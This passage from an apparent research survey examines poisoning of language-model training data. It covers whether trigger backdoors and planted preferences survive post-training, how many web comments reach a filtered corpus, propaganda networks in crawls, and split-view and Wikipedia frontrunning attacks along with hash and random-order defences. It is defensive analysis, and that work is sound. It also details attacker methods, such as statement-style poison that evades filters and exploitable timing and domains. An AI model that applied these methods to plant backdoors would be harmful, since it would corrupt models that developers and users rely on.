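| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | no run | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | no run | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 had none at the two smaller ones. The results for 50,000 documents show why single runs are weak evidence. The largest model was less vulnerable than the middle one, but it should have been at least as vulnerable if only the number of documents mattered. The 20.8% result is also higher than any of the three main runs at the same model size, even though those runs used about ten times as many poisoned documents, in a corpus two and a half times as large. Either the extra clean text weakened the attack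 in the main runs or the single run was lucky, and the data don't show which.

To repeat the strongest version of this attack on the hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 500,000 documents (one in 20,000) if success depends on the number of documents, or about 50 million (one in 200) if it depends on their share of tokens. A provenance control with 90% recall would cut 500,000 poisoned documents to 50,000, a reduction that nearly eliminated the backdoor at 4 billion parameters. The same control would do nothing useful against a gibberish backdoor if the attacker had placed a few thousand documents. How strict a control must be therefore depends on which behaviour the developer is trying to prevent, and for complex behaviours a moderately strict control may be more useful than the figure of 250 suggests.

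### Plain statements and example dialogues

Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two styles. The documents behind the results above stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, as technical notes or documentation would. A second set showed the link in example dialogues, as Zhang and colleagues had done, with a user's message containing the trigger and an assistant replying with the command. With the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time when the poison used statements and 3.2% when it used dialogues. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

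Their explanation is that the two styles teach different things. Dialogues teach a pattern of response, which post-training can overwrite because it consists largely of dialogues that teach better responses in similar situations. Statements teach something closer to knowledge of what a situation calls for. Clean post-training teaches the agent how to issue commands but doesn't correct that knowledge, so the agent still uses it when choosing what to do. The statements also have no fixed layout to tie the behaviour to, which may help it carry over to a conversation format that wasn't in the poison.

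The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not show the dialogue version fading. At 4 billion parameters, it scored 0.0% before post-training, when the test format was still unfamiliar to the model, and 3.3% after instruction tuning. Later stages changed the score very little. The dialogues may therefore have taught the behaviour in a form that never transferred to the new format, leaving nothing for post-training to overwrite. Dialogues can have lasting effects when the behaviour is simple enough, as the gibberish backdoor showed.

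*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defensive technique, gives a further reason for caution. The team continued pretraining existing models on synthetic documents about good conduct, to see whether this would shape behaviour after later training. One test used a fictional charter of seven rules for dispatching trading ships. The added documents covered all seven, but the final fine-tuning gave practice in only five. In the largest model, of roughly 110 billion parameters, the added documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the team replaced worked examples of those two rules with an equal amount of description.

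Here description alone did worse than description with examples, which looks like the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found, but the tasks were quite different. An agent that has learned a fixed command only has to reproduce it, whereas a dispatcher has to apply a rule to a new set of ships, and examples presumably help more with that. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown whether behaviour beyond a memorised string can last as well. For the attack they tested, statements are the stronger form of poison, and they are harder for content filters to recognise than dialogues. It is too early to assume that statements are stronger for every behaviour.

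### A brand preference that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues ran a training experiment whose results suggest the opposite. They pretrained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor. They used three pairs of companies, in cars, aircraft and vaccines, and trained separate models for each pair. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. The score was how often the model assigned a higher probability to the favoured company's version of a sentence, and an unpoisoned model scored a little over 50%.

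After pretraining, the models went through instruction tuning on clean chat and safety data. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, at a poison rate of 0.1%. The last column is simple division.

| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining (points) | Increase after instruction tuning (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
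| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Models of every size acquired the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it during instruction tuning. Raising the poison rate barely helped the preference survive. At 1.3 billion parameters, poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% left increases of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points after tuning, although the lowest rate had produced a much smaller effect than the others before tuning. With only 20 test items for each pair of companies, differences of a point or two mean little, and it is unclear whether the largest models retained any real preference.

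Graf and colleagues also varied the layout by labelling the speakers as in a chat transcript, marking only the question and answer, or using no labels. Without labels, the effect at 1.3 billion parameters fell from 18.2 points to −0.3, which was slightly worse for the attacker than the result with either kind of label. In the two smallest models, the effect lasted best without labels. The unlabelled texts were still questions followed by answers, so they don't test Hu and colleagues' claim about plain statements.

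### Why one effect grew with model size and the other shrank

Taken at face value, the two experiments suggest that in a production model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the agent backdoor would be more dangerous and the brand preference would be harmless. But the studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Agent backdoor (Hu and colleagues) | Brand preference (Graf and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
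| Behaviour | A fixed command after a trigger | A slant on a topic, with no trigger |
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Corpus | 100 billion tokens for every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.1% | About 100 million for every size | From about 2.6 million to 52 million |
| Variety of poison | Many topics and up to 50 writing styles | 40 questions and answers, repeated |
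| Measure | Harmful command in any of 32 attempts | Relative probability of two sentences |
| Post-training | Instruction tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Instruction tuning |

Some of these differences can't explain the conflict. Graf and colleagues' larger models received about 20 times as much poison as the smallest, which should have made the preference more durable. Hu and colleagues' backdoor lasted better despite more stages of post-training, and it barely changed after the first stage. The lenient count over 32 attempts inflates the success rate but doesn't account for its rise with model size, since the rate per attempt rises too.

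The experiments measured slightly different things. Graf and colleagues could compare the same preference before and after instruction tuning and see how much was lost. In the agent experiment, the model did not yet know the format after pretraining, so only the final level is informative. Larger models may have initially learned the backdoor so much better that they ended at a higher level even after losing some of it.

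Variety may also matter. Hu and colleagues generated their documents from 20 technical fields with 500 topics each, so that the behaviour would carry over to new situations. By rough arithmetic, Graf and colleagues' largest model would have seen each of its 40 short texts about 20,000 times. That much repetition could tie the preference closely to the wording and layout of the examples, so that a change of format would disturb it. This would explain some of the fading, though it doesn't obviously explain why larger models lost more.

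The most likely explanation is the type of behaviour and how it relates to the post-training data. Ordinary instruction tuning changes how a model answers all kinds of questions, including which company is better. Larger models generally learn more from the same examples, so the same instruction data should move them further from what they learned in pretraining. A backdoor is largely protected from this because its trigger does not appear in the clean examples. In the agent experiment, those examples even strengthened a skill the backdoor relied on by teaching the model to issue commands.

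Baines and colleagues support the idea that contradiction is what removes a planted tendency. In their main experiment, they trained the 110 billion parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter even when it costs money. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Their study wasn't about attacks, and they planted the tendency late and openly. But the effect of a very large amount of text survived fine-tuning that was neutral towards it, and a tiny amount of opposing data overrode it. A developer can't use this against a hidden backdoor without knowing which behaviour to oppose.

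Results from the same models showed that conversation can be a misleading test. After the 164 examples had reversed its choices, the model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in chat about as often as before. An implanted behaviour could therefore persist in an agent's actions without appearing in its chat responses, or the reverse. This could explain part of the disagreement between Graf and colleagues, who measured sentence probabilities, and Hu and colleagues, who measured commands.

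Zhang and colleagues, however, found that planted preferences between products survived instruction tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They measured these preferences by sentence probabilities, and their comparisons included the three pairs of companies that Graf and colleagues later reused. Their dose for each pair was smaller, because they divided the poison among 100 comparisons. The most obvious remaining explanation for the different results is that the two teams used different instruction data. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear effect of model size, except for the backdoor that repeats prompts. An experiment could test whether survival depends on the kind of behaviour planted by putting a preference and a backdoor in the same models and giving them the same post-training. Until someone runs it, a developer has reason to expect post-training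 to weaken some slanted claims but no good reason to expect it to remove backdoors.

### Late training on curated data

Midtraining uses a higher proportion of selected text. If that text is clean, it might weaken what the model learned from earlier poison, as further clean training slowly did in the language-switching experiment. Poison that gets into midtraining itself would have less later training to survive.

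The best evidence on timing comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the text, ten times the poison rate in the agent experiment. The researchers aimed to improve models, but their method is close to that of an attacker who wants to shift a model's general conduct without a trigger.

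Adding documents about well-behaved systems reduced the share of harmful choices in test scenarios from 45% to 9% before post-training. After instruction tuning and preference training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without the added documents. So a general disposition planted at this dose outlasted post-training, unlike most of the brand preference. Tice and colleagues note that their safety data dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, and included very little about the deception and power-seeking in their test. This fits the idea that planted tendencies survive when later training doesn't contradict them.

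The team then added the documents only at the end. In one version they spread about 500 million tokens over midtraining, and in another they put the same amount into a final stage that made up the last 1% of training. Before post-training, documents added later changed the model more. After post-training, the final-stage version made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version that received about ten times as many documents throughout training.

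Timing mattered even more for the documents about badly behaved systems. Spreading them throughout training raised harmful choices from 45% to 51% at first, but after post-training the model behaved better than one that had never received them. Only adding them late produced a lasting increase. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a similar bias towards recent data when they added faint numerical watermarks to some training passages. They could detect watermarks more easily in the model if the passages came later in training.

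None of these experiments tested the case a defender most wants to know about, where documents are planted only during pretraining and a clean midtraining stage follows. Hu and colleagues didn't test it either, because they had no midtraining stage. A well-vetted final phase might remove much of the poison in the main corpus, but a developer who relaxed the earlier controls for that reason would be guessing.

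The case for strictly controlling the late-training data itself is stronger, because a given amount of text has more influence there. This also takes much less work, since Olmo 3's midtraining mix is less than 2% of the size of its main mix. But part of that midtraining mix is Common Crawl text chosen for its quality score, and a high score doesn't show who wrote a page.

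## Estimating how many planted documents reach the training data

An attacker on the open web has to plant more documents than the attack needs, because most of what a crawler saves never reaches a training corpus. If each planted document has probability p of ending up in the final corpus (the inclusion probability), the attacker has to plant about n/p documents to get n of them included.

Graf and colleagues estimated p in July 2026 with a method they call HalfLife. Their attacker can use websites as any visitor can and run the filtering tools that some developers publish. The attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will collect and has no access to the developer's systems. They mainly examined attacks through comment sections.

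### How HalfLife works

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

A page is injectable if the attacker can place text on it. The text is captured if it remains after a crawler has saved the page and a tool has extracted the plain text. The page then has to pass the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues measured each later step only on pages that had passed the earlier ones, so multiplying the pass rates doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

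For the first step, they took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and searched the pages' code for signs of a comment system. For the other two, they took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced the comments with poisoned ones, and ran the altered pages through the text extractor and filters used for Olmo 3. Each poisoned comment was a question and answer totaling about 38 words. The last column below is calculated by multiplication.

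| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through about 5.5% of the captured pages, and the inclusion probability is about 0.13%, or one page in 750. Deduplication made no difference in this test.

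The filters barely distinguished poison from ordinary comments. When Graf and colleagues left the real comments in place, 7.2% of the captured pages passed, so the pipeline removed most of the poisoned pages only because it discards most pages of any kind. They also had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the pipeline. This did not significantly increase the share of poisoned pages that passed, presumably because whether a page passes depends mostly on the rest of its content.

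### How many attempts an attack would take

At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus has to try about 186,000 random pages. But an attacker can see which pages have comments and would choose those. On these pages, the probability is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so 250 documents take about 6,300 attempts. Keeping to English pages would avoid most of the losses at the language filters and might reduce the number to about 2,600.

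Graf and colleagues consider attempts on 100,000 to 1 million pages feasible with automated posting, which gives a rough standard for judging provenance controls. An attacker facing a control with recall r needs 1/(1 − r) times as many attempts. If the attacker needs 6,300 attempts without the control, they need 63,000 at 90% recall and 630,000 at 99%, which is still within the range Graf and colleagues consider feasible.

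### Where the estimate could be wrong

The 3.4% figure covers pages that have comments, but an attacker can't necessarily post on all of them. In a separate, larger sample of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, had a form that accepted posts without an account. If the same share held in the first sample, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take about 820,000 attempts on random pages. An attacker who looked for open forms first would avoid most of the extra attempts.

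Spam filters, posting limits and human moderators could matter more, and a saved copy of a page doesn't show whether a site has them. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test copies of WordPress with default settings. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments. The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already saved, and it leaves out the chance that a moderator deletes the comment before the crawler returns, or that the crawler never returns.

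The comments may also be too short for the 250 figure to apply. A 38-word comment is about 50 tokens, while the documents behind that figure averaged about 1,680. No experiment has shown that 250 documents with one short poisoned passage each would be enough. When Graf and colleagues trained models on their brand comparisons, the lowest dose for the smallest model was about 26,000 tokens, as much text as 520 comments. That dose raised the preference for the favoured company by 3 points before post-training. The largest model's lowest dose was equivalent to about 10,000 comments.

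The table applies the HalfLife probabilities to the hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, under different assumptions about what the attacker needs.

| What the attack needs | Comments in the corpus | Attempts on random pages | Attempts on pages with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents of any length | 250 | 186,000 | 6,300 |
| As much poisoned text as 250 long documents | 8,400 | 6.2 million | 210,000 |
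| 0.001% of all tokens | 2 million | 1.5 billion | 51 million |

A Common Crawl snapshot holds roughly 2 billion pages, so the last row would require posting on about three-quarters of the snapshot's pages that have comments. That looks out of reach for most attackers. The last row applies if the attack depends on a fixed share of the corpus, as general damage does. For a simple backdoor, one of the first two rows is more likely to apply, and the evidence doesn't show which. Longer comments would reduce the number needed in the second row, but a smaller share of them might survive. A 38-word comment is too short for Olmo 3's removal of repeated passages to catch, but a longer one might be caught.

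The filtering probability comes from a single pipeline, and other pipelines can give very different results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same documents from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers writing with deliberate errors, through the published filtering rules of three public datasets. C4's rules kept 50.8% of the documents, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.1%. These were whole documents, so the figures don't carry over directly to comments. But if the last factor in HalfLife varied that widely, the number of random pages needed for 250 documents would range from about 20,000 to about 10 million.

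Survival also depended heavily on page layout. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues generated meaningless text in several formats, and the share that passed FineWeb's rules ranged from 0% to 91.9%. An inclusion probability therefore applies to one kind of text in one pipeline, and a developer who wants a usable number has to measure it on their own system.

Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data, and conclude that comments can affect more of the corpus. The comparison shows how much of the data strangers could alter by each route. It does not predict how much poison a corpus contains, because an attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach 0.13%. The percentages also have different bases, since 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering and 0.067% is a share of the documents that remain afterwards.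 The comparison is a good reason to examine comment sections at least as closely as Wikipedia, which earlier work on poisoning has studied more.

### Why advertisements failed as a route

Graf and colleagues found more than 1 million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, but none contained a text advertisement. Online advertising would otherwise seem an even easier way to plant text, because anyone can buy space through an automated exchange, and the advertisement then appears on many sites whose owners never approved it individually.

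Common Crawl saves the HTML that a server first sends and doesn't run the scripts on the page. Automated ads load only when those scripts run, so 93% of the ad slots were empty placeholders. Most of the rest contained advertising code that the researchers could not classify, and a few contained image banners without text.

Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team also loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most slots then filled, but 76% of them held an embedded page whose contents the browser keeps separate from the main page. About 6% produced readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. It was either topic suggestions generated by Google or stray program code.

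HalfLife multiplies its factors, so advertising's near-zero capture probability rules it out as a route, however many pages carry advertisements. A defender who counted only exposed pages would have ranked advertising as a serious threat. The low capture probability depends on how crawlers and browsers work today, and it applies only to advertisements placed by automated exchanges. A sponsored article that a publisher puts on its own page would reach the crawler as ordinary text.

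A real influence operation has run into the same obstacle. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined sites belonging to Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media under other names. It found that the sites load their articles by script, and that the copies the lab checked in Common Crawl contained no article text. Press releases on the same network were ordinary text, and the crawl did capture them. When the lab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the beginning of a release from a Chinese state broadcaster, the model continued it almost word for word.

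### What real campaigns have achieved

Text published on the web may never enter a training corpus, and text in a corpus may not noticeably change a model. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, but reports of real campaigns often treat publication as proof of success.

Poison Fountain is an openly declared attempt to poison training data. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) covered its launch in January 2026 and attributed it to people who work in AI development. According to The Register's report, *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the finding that a few malicious documents can be enough inspired the campaign. The report's anonymous source worked for a large US technology company. Participating website owners forward requests from AI crawlers to a central service, which answers each one with newly generated text or code.

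Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 322 of these documents by hand and found invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 68% of them. Few seem to have reached the public archive Common Crawl, which stored 14 documents from the service's own feed between January and June 2026. The researchers also searched the archive for one website that had set up the service independently and found no record of it. Commercial developers don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so their archives may hold more.

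No one has yet shown that Poison Fountain's output entered a finished training corpus or affected a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched a version of FineWeb that ends in June 2025, before the campaign began, and they trained no models on the output. The 250-document result that inspired the campaign may not apply to it, because that result concerned a backdoor. The campaign's scattered errors have no trigger, so their effect should depend on their share of the text on the same subjects.

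The same study did find one planted page in a released training dataset. The page came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps unwanted crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated pages to waste their time, not to teach a model anything. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of the maze in 2025. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb built from two of the crawls, which had captured 36 of those pages, and found one. When they ran archived maze pages through their own copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived, which would predict about one of the 36. A single page can't confirm that rate, but it suggests that a simulation like HalfLife's can get the filtering step about right.

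### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The best-known claims of deliberate poisoning concern the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to the American Sunlight Project, which studies such campaigns, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). In a March 2025 report for the rating company NewsGuard, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez said that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

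The NewsGuard summary refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", and a chatbot can repeat a page it has just found through a search engine without having trained on it. Many readers nevertheless took the findings as evidence of poisoned training data, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) described them that way. Despite its title, Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays a hoax that almost certainly worked through search. A journalist posted an invented ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Pretraining takes far longer than that.

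*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures than NewsGuard. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. Almost all the citations came from narrow questions with little reliable reporting, and the researchers concluded that gaps in information explain the citations better than manipulation does. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that labelled a claim as disinformation.

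That disagreement doesn't settle whether the planted documents reached the training data, because chatbots that can search the web don't show where a claim came from. An information gap and a deliberate campaign could also both be involved, since a network that publishes on neglected subjects is well placed to fill the gaps.

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's articles and found 37 from the main English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Some developers probably trained on a share of them. The lab expects the articles to skew future models but could not test this, because the model it used for its experiments, Llama 3.1 405B, has a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of them existed. Although 40,000 is far more than 250, the articles contain no known trigger, so the backdoor threshold doesn't apply to them either.

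Older material gave mixed results in the same model. When given the opening sentence of a false story about Ukrainian laboratories from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, the model completed the story almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model did not reproduce anything from a fake news site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archiving alone doesn't get text into a model. But models can't reproduce many of the pages they train on, so the failed test doesn't prove that Meta's filters removed the Doppelgänger pages.

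Developers can exclude a network once someone has identified its addresses. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model, describes a filter that removes the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions. The model's developers say they know of no earlier effort to filter training data for Russian state propaganda in this way.

### State media that nobody aimed at models

The evidence of both inclusion and effect is stronger for ordinary state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles in the FineWeb datasets from state-owned or state-influenced outlets, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media supplied 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all the pages in Uyghur. A campaign too small to matter in English could therefore make up a large share of a model's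 training data in a language with little text online.

The mix of state media pages also changed without any attack. In the English data, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers starting to block crawlers.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, with known Chinese government-scripted articles and with articles from an official app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this material. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% did. Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of the most distinctive phrases, so their developers had probably trained on such text too.

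The team further pretrained a 13 billion parameter Llama 2 model on scripted articles, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the time its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less strongly. Llama 2's earlier training data contained relatively little Chinese, and the articles came at the end of pretraining, so the same number spread through a large corpus would probably have less effect.

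The evidence on commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues had human raters do a blind comparison of answers about China. In 75.3% of cases, the raters judged the answer more favourable when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English. This is consistent with an effect of training data, but other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute.

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, so it isn't an example of a successful attack. But it does show that text can spread far beyond its source. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocked every such domain would still have kept most of them.

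## Checking that data has not changed since it was selected

An attacker who posts text on the open web can't be sure that a crawler will save it or that a filter will keep it. Some datasets remove much of this uncertainty because anyone can look up which web addresses the data will come from or when it will be copied. Carlini and colleagues described two attacks that exploit this in a paper released in 2023 and presented at a security conference in 2024. Both attacks depend on a gap between when someone judges the data to be good and when the copy used for training is made. Provenance controls work better against these attacks than against any other kind of poisoning, because the defender mainly has to check whether the data changed, which is easier than deciding whether to trust it.

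### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because distributing the images themselves would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Users download the images from these addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. An attacker who gains control of an address in the meantime can replace its image. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one image at the address and the user receives another.

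Buying expired domains is a cheap way to control some of the listed addresses, because whoever buys a domain decides what its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if it had no record in the Domain Name System (DNS) in either month, and as buyable if a domain registrar also offered it for sale. The figures in the last column below come from multiplication.

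| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Images buyable for $1,000 (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
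| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

The paper's text gives a slightly higher range, 0.02% to 0.79%, for the share that $1,000 would buy. Older datasets have more expired domains, but an attacker would get far more images for the same money in the large recent ones. In LAION-400M or COYO-700M, $60 was enough to control 0.01% of the data.

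A newly released list isn't safe either. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that someone could buy control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Compiling the list had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains collected to lapse.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each, logged the requests, and answered every one with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

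They then tested whether such an attacker, who cannot change the captions, could still do harm. They trained an image-and-text model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave six of ten target pictures the intended false label. A similar attack made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as explicit about 90% of the time.

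Text corpora are less exposed to this attack because Common Crawl stores the pages it visits. Everyone who downloads one of its snapshots gets the same text, even if the domains have since changed owners. The second attack targets the snapshots themselves.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, which many developers use for training. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on a page when it was copied. An attacker who knows when that will happen only needs to control the page briefly. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning.

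At the time of their study, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied its articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. The team could use public records of earlier snapshots to predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker would need to edit the article before then, but not so early that the edit might be removed before the copy. Without making any edits themselves, the team used 18 months of edit records to weigh these risks and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles.

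They call this estimate conservative about timing, but they also expect IP bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below it. A backdoor needs far less. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus. At that share, the hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents would contain 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, and an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to succeed with only one article in about 27,000.

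Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots finish sooner and run more predictably. In 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English datasets do.

### Hashes stop substitution but reject good data

Cryptographic hashes are a complete technical remedy for split-view poisoning. When the maintainer first collects an item x, they compute its hash H(x) and publish it beside the address. A user who later downloads x′ from that address keeps it only if H(x′) = H(x). An attacker who buys the domain can't produce different content with the same hash, so the download program discards any replacement. SHA-256, the function that Carlini and colleagues recommend, produces 32 bytes per item, so the hashes for 10 billion documents take up only 320 gigabytes.

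The main drawback is lost data, because websites often resize, crop and recompress their pictures, and the new files no longer match. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M images from 2018 and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, although only about 34,000 images had been on expired domains the year before.

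Images can change in much less than five years. Five months after LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its 408 million images no longer closely matched the originals, based on a comparison of image content instead of exact files. Only 8 million more had changed four months later, so some of the early difference may come from the researchers processing the images differently from the dataset's maintainers.

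Reviewers of the 2023 paper objected that the attack reveals no new weakness because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection, and that the reason may be that using it means losing some data.

Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash stays about the same when an image is resized or recompressed. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes of its images. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a meaningful defence.

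Another option is to check the domain instead of the file. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a policy for the outside code and other resources that websites load, which blocks any resource whose domain was registered after a chosen date. This guards against attacks like one in which criminals re-registered the domain of a defunct analytics service and used it to steal card details from shoppers on more than 40 online stores. A dataset user could apply the same rule by rejecting files from domains registered after the list was compiled.

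Such a rule would probably discard much less data than exact hashes. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten images, Carlini and colleagues found only three that had both changed their images and been registered again, and none was malicious. In two cases, the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it. The rule has a large gap, though, because it misses hacked sites and owners who swap the content on purpose.

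These checks are of little use on a newly crawled page. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends hashes for curated lists but notes that crawled data has no original curated version to hash. A developer can hash an archived page, but the hash shows only that the page hasn't changed since the crawl.

### Random order and a waiting period

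Hashes don't stop frontrunning either, because the snapshot the user checks is already poisoned. A defence has to make the attacker keep control of a page for longer than editors take to notice the change.

One way is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a given page's turn will come. If editors take an average time Δ to remove a malicious edit and the snapshot takes a time D, the protected share is roughly

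1 − Δ/D.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that a malicious edit to the English Wikipedia lasts 2.5 hours before it is reverted. If a snapshot is spread over 24 hours, saving articles in random order would protect about 90% of them against a single edit. This would add little delay, since the snapshot already takes nearly a day. The protection weakens if an attacker uses many accounts to restore the edit whenever someone removes it.

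The unprotected 10% is not directly comparable with the 6.5% that the attacker could reach without any defence, because the two estimates use different assumptions. The 6.5% is a deliberate underestimate that counts every uncertainty about timing as a failure for the attacker. A fairer baseline is the share of removals that take longer than an hour, about 32%, because an attacker could usually time an edit at least that closely. On that basis, random order would cut the attacker's chance from roughly a third to a tenth.

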